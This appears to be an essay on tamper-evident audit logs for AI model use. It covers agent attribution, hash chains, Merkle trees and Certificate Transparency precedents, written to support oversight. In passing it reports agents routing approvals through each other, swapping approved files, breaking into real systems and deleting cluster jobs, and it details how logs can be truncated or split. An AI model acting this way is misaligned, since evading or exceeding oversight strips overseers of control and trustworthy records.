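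If the vendor's platform had produced an entry like the specimen for every request, the credential field would have been correct, but the person field would have been wrong whenever a friend of the contractor was typing. Each of those entries would have looked to a reviewer like an evaluator using an evaluator's login. Scanning the prompts for attacks might not have helped either, because the group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection. The pool of legitimate users was also large. A security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

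Other fields could have exposed the group. Using one credential on several laptops at once is suspicious, and if the contractor had no assignment involving Mythos, a ticket check would have blocked the first request. Hurel and colleagues list leaked and badly shared evaluator credentials among the risks of outside access, and they recommend hardware security keys and logins that expire automatically.

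A hardware key makes it much harder to use a stolen password, but it does little to stop a willing accomplice, who can touch the key for a friend or type the friend's prompts. According to the Institute for Justice, a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running 10 unauthorised plate searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. A log of such a search identifies the deputy who ran it but not the co-worker who wanted the result. A company can make the holder of a credential answerable for everything done with it, which at least gives people a reason not to lend one. This is why the specimen's field is called "responsible person" instead of "user".

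### When an AI agent makes the call

The same field covers requests from agents. An agent cannot be disciplined or prosecuted, so each entry for an agent's request must be traceable to a human. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reviews compliance guidance under which the record of an agent's action should include the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the operation and the result of any policy check. Under this guidance, the system should also create the record at the time of the event, not reconstruct it after the job is finished.

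Reyes's request went through two agents. An investigator can use the parent entry numbers to trace A-3 back to A-1 and then to her login at 13:58. Each of these entries also includes her name, so an investigator can still connect the others to her if one is missing. The platform that starts the agents has to fill in these fields, since an agent that filled in its own could name anyone. The platform should also refuse to give an agent wider access than the person or agent that started it. Otherwise, Reyes could use an agent to reach a model she isn't allowed to access.

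Agents also act when nobody is present. According to Anthropic, a scheduled task in Claude Code runs even while its session is idle, and a message from another of the user's sessions can make an idle session resume work. The person who scheduled the task remains responsible for it. If that person leaves the company, a named person has to take it over, or it should stop. If agents belonging to different employees can message each other, the log entry should list both the sender and the owner of the session that made the call.

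Approval is harder. Separation of duties is the old rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive act. Jing quotes an industry analysis on how agents can get around this rule "by routing through each other". If A-1 asks for access and another of Reyes's agents approves it, the approver field contains a different name, but Reyes is behind both agents. The log therefore has to trace the approver back to a person too, and the system should reject the request if that person is also behind the request.

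Jing built a system in which one component drafts an action, another approves or rejects it, a third carries it out and a fourth audits the record. The first version checked only the description of an approved action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse old approvals. The rate rose to 100% once each approval could be used only once and only for the exact bytes approved.

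Approvals of that kind suit rare and serious acts, such as editing weights or starting a fine-tuning run. For these, the approver field could include a hash of the exact job. They would be impractical for prompts, because an agent can send hundreds a day, so Reyes has one approval that covers a single project and expires at 18:00. Jing did not test agents that collude.

### Metadata or full content

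An investigator could learn from metadata alone that Reyes's agents sent 1,400 requests to R-9 with its filters off, and under which ticket. The investigator could also notice odd hours, unusual volume or use of a model outside her project, but could not tell whether the prompts were test exercises or an attack on a real company.

Stored content can settle such questions months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search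 found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Metadata copied from the test settings would not have helped, because everyone believed the models had no internet access. A company that deleted transcripts after 90 days would also have lost those from the January incident.

The argument against keeping content in the log is that it could be exposed. A complete archive of prompts from an AI company would contain unpublished research, unfixed security flaws and the private worries of its staff. A thief would want it, and an executive might want it to find out which employee talked to a journalist.

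A reasonable compromise is to keep the metadata and hashes in the log for years, and the content in a separate encrypted store for at least a year. Investigators open the store only for a particular case. The hash proves that a transcript from the store is the original, and if someone deletes the transcript, the hash remains as evidence that it existed. Someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by comparing its hash with the one in the log, so the system should add a random value to the content before hashing and keep that value with the content.

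Log entries shown to outsiders can contain less detail. When Flock shows a police force which other agencies have searched its cameras, the list omits the officer's name, the licence plate and the typed reason, but keeps the agency, the date, the offence type and a unique search number (Colwell, 2025). A reviewer could use such a number to request the full entry. Without names, however, an outsider can't see whether one officer made 500 of the searches. Replacing each name with a fixed code would let them see this.

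### How many entries to expect

A company with 3,000 staff might produce about two million entries per working day, counting every request that staff and their agents send to a frontier model.

| Source | People | Requests per person per day (assumed) | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts typed by hand | 3,000 | 50 | 150,000 |
| Staff running one agent at a time | 2,000 | 200 | 400,000 |
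| Staff running teams of agents | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400,000 |
| Total | | | 1,950,000 |

The figure of 50 is a guess. The estimate of 200 is based on Anthropic's advice on Claude Code, which is that a firm with 200 users might reserve capacity for 20,000 tokens a minute each, or 9.6 million tokens each over eight hours. Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every request, and makes a new request each time the agent has used its tools. If the average request is 50,000 tokens long, that makes 192 requests a day. Reserved capacity probably exceeds actual use at an ordinary firm, but people who build AI probably use more than an ordinary firm's users do. Agent teams can use about seven times as many tokens as a single session, which gives the figure of 1,400.

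The estimate could be several times too high or too low, and it will soon be out of date. Claude Code now costs an average of around $13 per developer per active day, up from $6 a day in an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*. The estimate also leaves out automated training and testing, which produced many of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. Logging one entry per run, instead of one per request, would keep that traffic manageable.

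Storage is cheap at this scale. At 2 kilobytes an entry, the metadata takes 3.9 gigabytes a day, or about one terabyte over 250 working days. Assuming storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, a year's metadata would cost about $25 a month to keep. Full content at 4 bytes a token would take about 90 terabytes a year and cost about $2,250 a month, or far less if the company stored only the new text in each request. The risk of exposing the content is therefore a much better reason not to keep it than the cost of storage.

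Writing the entries reliably is harder than paying for them. Two million entries in an eight-hour day is about 70 per second, from many machines at once. Jing's log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. An honest company could lose entries this way and be unable to tell the gaps from deliberate deletions. To prevent that, the company can use a single logging service that numbers entries as they arrive, and can withhold each of the model's answers until the service confirms that it has saved the entry.

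## Making deletions and edits detectable

An administrator who wants to hide Ana Reyes's request to R-9 can change a field in the log entry, delete the entry, or delete it and every later entry. Defences range from file permissions to hash trees.

### Access controls and write-once storage

The simplest defence is a permission setting that lets the logging service add entries and lets hardly anyone delete them. But an administrator with root access (full control of a machine's operating system) can change the setting.

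Write-once storage protects a log physically rather than through a software setting, since nobody can erase one line from a burned disc or a printed page. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that preventing deletion takes hardware of this kind, because cryptography can only reveal that a deletion happened. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who wrote a book about hunting a computer intruder, attached a printer to a networked machine for this purpose. Cloud providers sell a software version that blocks deletion of a file until a set date, but the customer then has to trust the provider's code and staff.

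There are two ways to tamper with a log kept on a write-once disc. Someone who controls the computer can remove an entry from memory before it is written to the disc. The administrator can also copy a full disc, leaving out an entry, then replace the original with the copy and destroy the original. An auditor who never saw the original has nothing to compare the copy with, unless somebody kept a fingerprint of the original.

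### Hash chains

A hash chain produces such a fingerprint and updates it with every entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write it as

C(i) = H( C(i−1) ‖ X(i) )

where X(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and C(i) is the fingerprint of the whole log up to that entry. The chain starts from a fixed value, such as a row of zeros.

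*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that nobody can alter such a history and keep its final hash without breaking the hash function. The proof compares two different logs of the same length with the same final hash, working backwards from the end. If the inputs to the last hash differ, two inputs have produced the same hash (a collision), which nobody knows how to produce with SHA-256. If the inputs match, the last entries and the hashes before them are the same, and the proof repeats the comparison one step earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, this process must eventually find a collision. The simplest way to handle logs of different lengths is to store the number of entries with the final hash, so that a checker can reject a log of the wrong length.

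The proof is useful only to someone who kept the true final hash, because an administrator can edit an entry and then recompute the chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A bare hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

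Auditing a chain also requires a lot of data. To prove that an old entry belongs to the log, the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million entries, this means 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Every auditor eventually receives the whole log, which an AI company would resist both to protect its secrets and to avoid transferring so much data.

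### Destroying the keys

Forward-secure logging protects old entries on a machine that an intruder later takes over. Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining forward security for audit logs. Schneier and Kelsey built a similar system, and many later designs are based on it.

It uses a message authentication code, a short tag that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce the right tag or check it. The logging machine shares a starting key, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, each new entry takes three steps:

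1. Extend the hash chain: Y(j) = H( Y(j−1) ‖ entry j ).
2. Tag the result with the current key: Z(j) = MAC( A(j), Y(j) ).
3. Replace the key with its own hash, A(j+1) = H( A(j) ), and erase the old one.

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine just after entry 500, when its memory contains A(501). To alter entry 400, the intruder would need A(400) to make a new tag, and nobody can run a hash function backwards to get it. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can recompute every key and check every tag. But if the intruder arrives between steps 2 and 3, the old key is still in memory and the intruder can use it to alter the latest entry.

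The check has to cover every tag. Schneier and Kelsey let a reviewer send only the newest hash and tag to the trusted machine, because the newest hash depends on all the earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik found that this can miss edits. The intruder with A(501) can rewrite entries 300 to 500, recompute the chain, and write entry 501 with a valid tag. The tags on the rewritten entries no longer match, but a reviewer who checks only the newest tag will not notice until the trusted machine receives the full log and checks every tag.

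The more serious weakness, for an AI company, is the assumption that the machine was uncompromised until the break-in. The machine's own administrator has root access from the first day and can copy A(0). Anyone who saves hourly snapshots of the machine's memory, as a routine virtual machine backup might, also has the old keys. Whoever runs the trusted machine can forge anything. A version with digital signatures fixes this last problem, since a checker needs only public keys, but it doesn't stop an administrator who has the snapshots.

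Forward security is still worth having as a backup. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine could send each entry there as it is written, and a data centre normally has such a connection. If the connection fails, evolving keys would protect the entries waiting to be sent, provided the administrator of the logging machine was not already preparing to cheat.

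### Cutting off the end

None of the tags above stops an intruder from deleting the most recent entries, which record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. For example, an intruder can delete incriminating entries 480 to 500, leaving a log that ends at entry 479 with a valid tag. A formally closed log is safe from this attack because it ends with a closing record, but a log in daily use has no such record, and the trusted machine has no way to determine how long the log should be.

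The intruder cannot add a valid entry after 479, though, because it would need A(480), which the machine has erased. The log therefore has to stop there. The logging service can make such a gap suspicious by writing a heartbeat every ten seconds, an entry that contains the time, the latest entry number and the current hash. Ma and Tsudik objected to logging at a fixed rate because real events arrive unevenly and the machine would waste capacity. Heartbeats avoid most of that waste, since real events still get entries as they happen. They add 8,640 entries a day to the two million estimated earlier.

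A heartbeat stored only on the same machine as the log shows that something stopped the log, but the administrator can blame a crash. If the service also sends each heartbeat to an outside party, that party knows how far the log had got. The administrator could then cut off at most the last ten seconds of the log, and only before the next heartbeat is sent. Someone must still explain every gap, or people will learn that they can use outages to work unobserved.

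Two logging machines can also exchange their current hashes and each record the other's in its own log, as in a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey. Someone who rewrites one log must then rewrite the other too to avoid detection. An executive could order both rewrites within one company, so the scheme is more useful when the machines belong to different organisations.

Another way to detect truncation is to keep one running tag for the entire log. Suppose the tags of three entries are 0110, 1011 and 0001. The machine combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The running tag is 1101 after two entries and 1100 after three. To drop the third entry undetected, an intruder has to change the running tag back to 1101, which requires the third entry's own tag. The machine has discarded both that tag and the key that made it.

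A single tag can show that something in the log is wrong, but not where. An older system saved a tag for every entry in readable form, so an intruder could cut the log off after any entry and put that entry's tag at the end. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, which saves the running tag now and then in encrypted form so that an intruder cannot use it. An auditor can use the saved tags to work out how much of the log is intact.

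### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator who writes and signs the log may be cheating from the start, so the operator has to prove to auditors that it has kept every entry. Their history tree, a kind of Merkle tree, makes these proofs short.

An example with eight entries can be worked by hand if a toy rule replaces the hash function. The rule combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, adding 1, and keeping the last two digits. The numbers in the top row serve as the hashes of the eight entries.

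| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 47, 33, 80, 26, 59, 71, 34 |
| Pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 66, 60, 92, 52 |
| Groups of four (1–4, 5–8) | 19, 41 |
| Tree head | 45 |

The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 + 1 = 366, so its value is 66. The other values follow in the same way, up to the tree head, 45. The operator signs the head together with the number of entries and sends it to the auditors. (Real trees treat entries and combined values slightly differently, so that nobody can pass off a combined value as an entry.)

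An auditor who has the head and entry 5 can now check that the entry belongs to the log. The operator supplies three numbers: 59 for entry 6, 52 for entries 7 and 8, and 19 for entries 1 to 4. The auditor hashes entry 5 to get 26 and works upwards:

- 26 and 59 give 92.
- 92 and 52 give 41.
- 19 and 41 give 45, which matches the signed head.

The auditor has learned nothing about the other seven entries except three hashes.

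A consistency proof shows that a later tree only added entries to an earlier one. When the log had six entries, its head combined 19 (entries 1 to 4) with 92 (entries 5 and 6), which gives 02. To link that head to the present one, the operator supplies 19, 92 and 52. The auditor combines 19 and 92 to get 02, the old head, then combines 92 and 52 to get 41, and 19 and 41 to get 45, the new head. Both heads are built from 19 and 92, so the first six entries are the same in both trees. This example leaves out empty branches, which Crosby and Wallach fill with a blank, changing the numbers but not the argument.

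Suppose the administrator edits entry 3, changing its hash from 33 to 43. The pair 3–4 becomes 90 instead of 60, the first group of four becomes 29 instead of 19, and the head becomes 75 instead of 45. If the administrator keeps 45 as the head, an auditor who asks for entry 3 will calculate 75 and see that it does not match. If the administrator signs 75 as the new head, the consistency proof fails with either value for the first group. Using 19 gives the correct earlier head but the wrong new one, while using 29 gives the correct new head but makes the earlier one 32 instead of 02. A patient cheat could find other numbers that fit this toy rule, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

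The proof for entry 5 would still succeed after the edit if the administrator supplied the old 19 and kept the old head, so a proof about one entry doesn't guarantee that its neighbours are unchanged. Crosby and Wallach insist that if the operator knows nobody will ever check a particular head, the entries under it are open to tampering and the log is no longer tamper-evident. Auditors can check at random, since an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. At least one auditor has to be honest, and auditors have to compare the heads they receive, because an operator could show different trees to different people.

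The proofs stay small because each doubling of the log adds only one hash. A log of a billion entries, or about two years of the traffic estimated earlier, has 30 levels, so a proof takes 960 bytes at 32 bytes a hash. With a hash chain of that length, a proof would need 500 million hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced proofs of about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million entries. In PunkGo, a log for the actions of AI agents that Zhang (2026) presents in *Right to History*, proofs take 448 bytes for 10,000 entries. Companies can build such logs with existing software such as Trillian, which transparency.dev describes in *Verifiable data structures*.

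An auditor can also use the tree to check that a search result is complete. In Crosby and Wallach's design, certain entries carry a flag, every branch containing a flagged entry carries it too, and the hashes cover the flags. A company could flag each entry in which someone used a model with its refusals turned off. An auditor who searched for those entries would receive them, plus a stub for each branch without the flag, and could verify that none was missing. The same method lets a company delete old routine entries on schedule and prove that it deleted nothing else. The company has to choose the flags when the log begins, and the search will miss any entry that should have been flagged but wasn't.

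### The gap before an entry is sealed

All these protections begin when the system seals an entry, by tagging it or including it in a signed head. Until then, an administrator can delete the queued entry, change the name in it or move it, and the system will seal the altered data. At two million entries in an eight-hour day, a log that signs a new head once a minute has up to about 4,200 entries exposed at a time.

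In ordinary computing this gap is hard to close. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) explain in *HARDLOG* that sending each record to safe storage immediately would slow a machine too much, so existing systems send records in batches, for example after tens of seconds. Their system uses a separate audit device and gives the most critical records priority. Storing those records still takes about 15 milliseconds in the worst case, while a simple attack on a test machine took about 5.

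Nitro instead signs each record in the core of the operating system as the event happens, before the record joins any queue. An intruder who gains root access milliseconds later can still delete the record, but the running tag will reveal the deletion. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server, against QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this type. QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of its records, mostly because the standard Linux logger beneath it drops data under load. Nitro lost 0% to 2.2% and ran 10 to 25 times faster in these tests.

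These systems record every file that a program opens and every process it starts, which can produce a huge number of small events. A log of model use receives only about 70 entries a second, and the model often takes seconds to answer. An AI company can therefore make the user wait, which the designers of general-purpose loggers usually cannot do.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how waiting for a record to reach permanent storage affects performance. Its prototype records a decision about an AI request and returns a signed receipt stating whether the record has reached permanent storage. The table lists its results alongside those of other systems. The systems ran on different machines with different workloads, so the numbers indicate only rough scale and can't be used to rank them.

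| System | What it does for each entry | Median delay | Entries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beshane, without waiting for the disk | Writes and signs a record that a crash could still erase | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Beshane, waiting for the disk | Confirms storage, then returns a receipt | 16 ms | about 242 |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chains the entry and builds a tree for every 100 | 0.05 ms | not given |
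| Zhang | Checks an agent's permissions and adds its action to a Merkle log | under 1.3 ms | about 400 |
| Crosby and Wallach, 2009 hardware | Adds the entry and signs a new commitment | not given | 1,750 |

Reyes's request in the specimen entry took 21 seconds, so another 16 milliseconds would add less than 0.1% to that time. Capacity is more likely to be a problem. A limit of 242 entries a second is more than three times the estimated average, but a burst from a large team of agents could exceed it. Adding workers did not increase the capacity of Beshane's prototype, because it writes entries one at a time to avoid gaps in their numbering. To handle more entries, a company could run several numbered logs or save a group of waiting entries in one disk operation.

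Sealing is quick. Beshane's system built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and a tree of 100 records in about a tenth of a millisecond. A company could easily sign a new head every second, which would cut the exposed entries from 4,200 to about 70.

Waiting until an entry is saved to disk protects it from crashes, but an administrator with root access can still rewrite the disk. Beshane's threat model excludes attackers who replace the code, keys and logs together, and those who roll the whole directory back to an older valid copy. Zhang makes a similar exclusion for PunkGo. To protect against such attackers, the confirmation has to come from a machine they do not control.

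Keeping a receipt outside the operator's control helps with this. If the operator later drops the entry, anyone with the receipt can demand the matching record and show that it is missing. The system shouldn't rely on Reyes to keep the receipt, because she would want to throw it away if she had misused R-9. Crosby and Wallach therefore have users forward each signed commitment to auditors immediately, before a user and the operator have time to collude. In a company, it is safer for the gateway in front of the model to send the commitment automatically.

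How long the gateway waits before allowing an action should depend on the action. For an ordinary prompt, the gateway could save and sign the request before the model starts, save the hash of the answer before releasing it, and send the next tree head to an outside party within a second or so, without waiting for confirmation. Before allowing someone to edit weights or start a fine-tuning run, it could wait for the outside party to confirm that it has received the new tree head. These actions are rare, so even a minute's delay would hardly matter. If every prompt had to wait for confirmation, an outage at the outside party would stop the company's research, and managers would soon remove the check.

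The company also needs a rule for when its own log fails. Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests after a failed write, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. That is a sensible default for a guardrail-free model. If an engineer urgently needs to deal with a dangerous model, a local log with evolving keys could take over until the main log recovers.

### What a blockchain adds

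A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and check, so no single party can change an old record unnoticed. A company can store its tree heads on one, a practice called anchoring. The log entries stay private because each anchor contains only a 32-byte hash and a link to the previous anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built such a system and examined when it is better than the alternatives. They conclude that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, a shared log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute had not agreed on a neutral party to hold the commitments.

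In the tests, only the version with anchoring caught an operator who kept two different histories, and it did so in all ten attempts. But the tests included no version in which outsiders held signed heads. An auditor with the signed head of the original history would have noticed the mismatch in the same way, so the comparison is less favourable to blockchains than it looks.

An AI company can choose its outside holders in advance, for instance a regulator, an audit firm and a few board members. If each has a signed head of the log, a blockchain adds little. A blockchain is more useful if nobody trusts any available holder, as might happen between companies in rival countries, or if one government could pressure all the holders at once. Even then, it preserves only the hash, so if someone destroys the entries, it can show that a log existed but can't recover what the log said. The operator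 can also delay posting a hash to the blockchain, so someone has to watch for late ones.

Cost need not be the deciding factor. It depends on how many anchors the company writes, not on how many entries each one covers. At the prices that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, an anchor costs about $6.90 on Ethereum and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. One anchor a minute would cost roughly $9,900 a day on Ethereum and $3.30 a day on the cheaper network. An older method is cheaper still. Crosby and Wallach suggest that a timestamping service could print its latest commitment in a newspaper.

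### False entries and missing ones

A Merkle tree can reveal that an entry was changed, but not whether it was true when it was written. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user can insert garbage, and Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that a machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants. Every proof would succeed for an entry made with a borrowed login or a false purpose. But an executive who claimed an emergency in March cannot change the entry to an approved experiment in June, once the facts have come out, without detection.

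Events that never reach the log are harder to detect than false entries, because they leave nothing to check against other records. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not attempt completeness. An action that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry, and the hashes of the remaining entries are still consistent. In the case of the Anthropic employee whose agent deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster, there was no monitoring record to tamper with. An administrator can also keep events out of the log by changing the logging software in advance to skip one account. To find unlogged use, an investigator needs records from outside the log, such as how long the chips were running.

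## Letting outsiders check the log, as is done for web certificates

A tree head exposes tampering only if people outside the company keep copies and compare them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, has applied this approach for more than a decade to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An AI company could copy much of this system, but one essential part is hard to reproduce.

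### The DigiNotar break-in

A certificate links a web address to a cryptographic key, which lets a browser tell a bank's real site from a fake. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any web address.

In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for many sites. On 28 August somebody used one for google.com to intercept the connections of users in Iran. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (2014), by a Google engineer who worked on the remedy, reports that DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 false certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar did not have records of them all. When browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, they also cut off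 Dutch government services that relied on it, and people could not buy or sell cars. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

Google addressed this by putting certificates in public logs. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the owner of the address can find it in the logs. According to *Our Story*, a history on the Certificate Transparency project's website, Google started the first log in March 2013. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published the design that June as *RFC 6962*.

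### How a certificate gets into a log

The project's website, Certificate Transparency, describes the process in steps, which come down to these:

1. A site's owner asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the owner controls the address and drafts a precertificate, which contains a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually 24 hours.
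3. The authority copies the promises into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner.
4. Each log adds the precertificate to its Merkle tree and signs a new tree head.
5. A browser that opens the site checks the promises in the certificate and refuses to connect normally if there are too few.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the new entries and alert the owners of the addresses. An owner who never ordered the certificate can then raise the alarm.

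The precertificate avoids a circular dependency. The final certificate has to contain the log operators' promises to add it, but an operator cannot promise to add something it has not received.

Laurie's team first wanted each certificate to contain a full proof that it was in the log. But a reliable log runs on machines in several places, which have to agree on the order of entries before anyone can compute the proof. That could take hours or even days during an outage, and the certificate authorities refused to wait. The log therefore signs a promise to add the certificate later, which takes under a millisecond plus the time to store the certificate safely. The designers accepted that a false certificate could work for a period before it appeared in the log, and a dishonest log operator would use that whole period.

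Step 5 gives the authorities a reason to log certificates. Laurie wrote that if browsers reject every unlogged certificate, nobody can misissue a certificate without being detected. Browser makers introduced the rule gradually to avoid breaking large parts of the web. Chrome first applied it in January 2015 to Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities make extra checks. Chrome then applied the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple followed that October.

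Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy now requires promises from at least two different log operators. Firefox's rule, found in its source code on Searchfox, is modelled on Chrome's and requires two promises for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one. To hide a false certificate, an attacker therefore has to control an authority and at least two logs.

### Newer logs

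The original design became expensive as the web grew. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, decided to retire its old logs. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Running the logs cost nearly a million dollars a year, mostly because they were stored in large databases, and readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it. Several important logs elsewhere had also failed to add certificates within the promised time, and browsers can stop trusting a log that does this.

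The replacement splits the tree into files called tiles, each holding 256 hashes or certificates when full. A full tile never changes, so cheap file storage can serve it to any number of readers. The new logs also drop the 24-hour promise. They add certificates to the tree in batches and reply to the authority after a brief wait, once the entries are in place. Let's Encrypt planned to stop writing to its old logs at the end of November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026.

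Chrome began accepting tiled logs in 2025, but still required one promise from an old-style log in case the new software failed. That November, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome drop the requirement, because three operators already ran accepted tiled logs and many of the main monitors could read them.

Tiles would suit an AI company too. Two million entries a day would fill about 7,800 tiles, and an outside auditor could copy all the entry hashes by downloading 64 megabytes a day. The short wait before a reply would also work with a gateway that saves each entry before it releases the model's answer.

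### Two versions of one log

Merkle proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two logs. In the earlier example with eight entries, the honest log had the head 45 and the log with a doctored third entry had the head 75. An AI company could sign both heads, give 75 to a regulator and 45 to its board, and keep adding entries to both logs. In this attack, called a split-view attack, every proof succeeds as long as each reader receives proofs from only one of the logs. On the web, a dishonest log operator could show browsers a version of the log that contains a false certificate for google.com and show Google a version without it.

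The attack fails as soon as two readers compare heads. If the heads cover the same number of entries but differ, the operator's signatures prove that it kept two versions. If one head is newer, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce.

Laurie proposed that browsers and websites compare tree heads through "gossip". Each time a browser connected to a site, the two would exchange a few tree heads along with the ordinary traffic. They would not have to store many, because a newer head replaces an older one once somebody has proved that the two are consistent. The details were still unsettled in 2014.

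Chrome also checks whether log operators keep their promises to log certificates. Until March 2022, it required one promise to come from a log that Google ran. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* points out that several log operators could still collude by signing promises for a certificate and then leaving it out of their logs. To detect this, Chrome takes promises from certificates it encounters on the web and checks whether the certificates are in the logs. Its engineers also monitor the logs for missing certificates and inconsistent trees, and they aim to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*).

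Witnesses are a more general solution. A witness stores the last head it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new head, the witness checks the consistency proof and countersigns only if the new tree extends the old one. It does not need to see any entries, and it stores so little that one group of witnesses can serve many unrelated logs. *Monitor the Auditor*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a similar service for logs of encryption keys. Cloudflare checks each log's proofs and signs them, and the log passes the signatures on to its users. Anyone can recheck Cloudflare's work with a public tool.

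Readers then have to reject any head with too few countersignatures, and choosing the minimum takes some care. Suppose a company has five witnesses and readers require countersignatures from three of them. To maintain two versions of the log, the company needs three countersignatures on each, or six in total. An honest witness signs only one version, so four honest witnesses supply four signatures, and one dishonest witness who signs both versions is enough to supply the other two. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, a split view takes 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

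| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

A threshold of four out of five witnesses seems sensible for an AI company, provided they do not all answer to the same government or investor.

Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority that also ran a log, produced a split view by accident. It had used the log's real signing key on a test system, and the key signed two different trees. The mistake became known in May 2016, and Izenpe was eventually disqualified as a log operator. Readers of a log cannot tell such a mistake from fraud, because the signatures look the same. An AI company would have to keep its log's key off test machines, or it could sign two histories by accident and have to explain them to a regulator.

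### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, one of which Google ran, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) disclosed it four days later. Symantec had created the precertificate during an internal test, and it was valid for only one day.

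Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the public logs. After a second audit, Symantec disclosed another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which meant that its first count had covered less than 1% of the total.

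The second half of this story is more instructive for an AI company. Without a record to compare it with, outsiders might have had to accept Symantec's own investigation. Google also had unusual power to act on what it found. It told Symantec that Chrome might show warnings for any Symantec certificate issued from June 2016 onward that was not in the logs. It also demanded an outside audit to check, among other things, whether Symantec protected its internal audit logs from tampering. All the major browsers and operating systems eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

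The case is weaker evidence that public logs work when nobody has a strong reason to check them. Google designed the system, ran some of the logs, made the browser and owned the domain named on the certificate, so it looked harder than most organisations would have.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it missed twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service it runs that millions of devices use to look up websites. It missed them even though it runs public certificate logs and a monitoring service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates.

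Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued the first of the twelve certificates in February 2024 and the last in August 2025. It told Cloudflare that they were for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong addresses. All twelve were in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued, when a post appeared on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports sent to them directly, and learned of the problem from a mailing list on 3 September. Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina's certificates, 77 minutes later.

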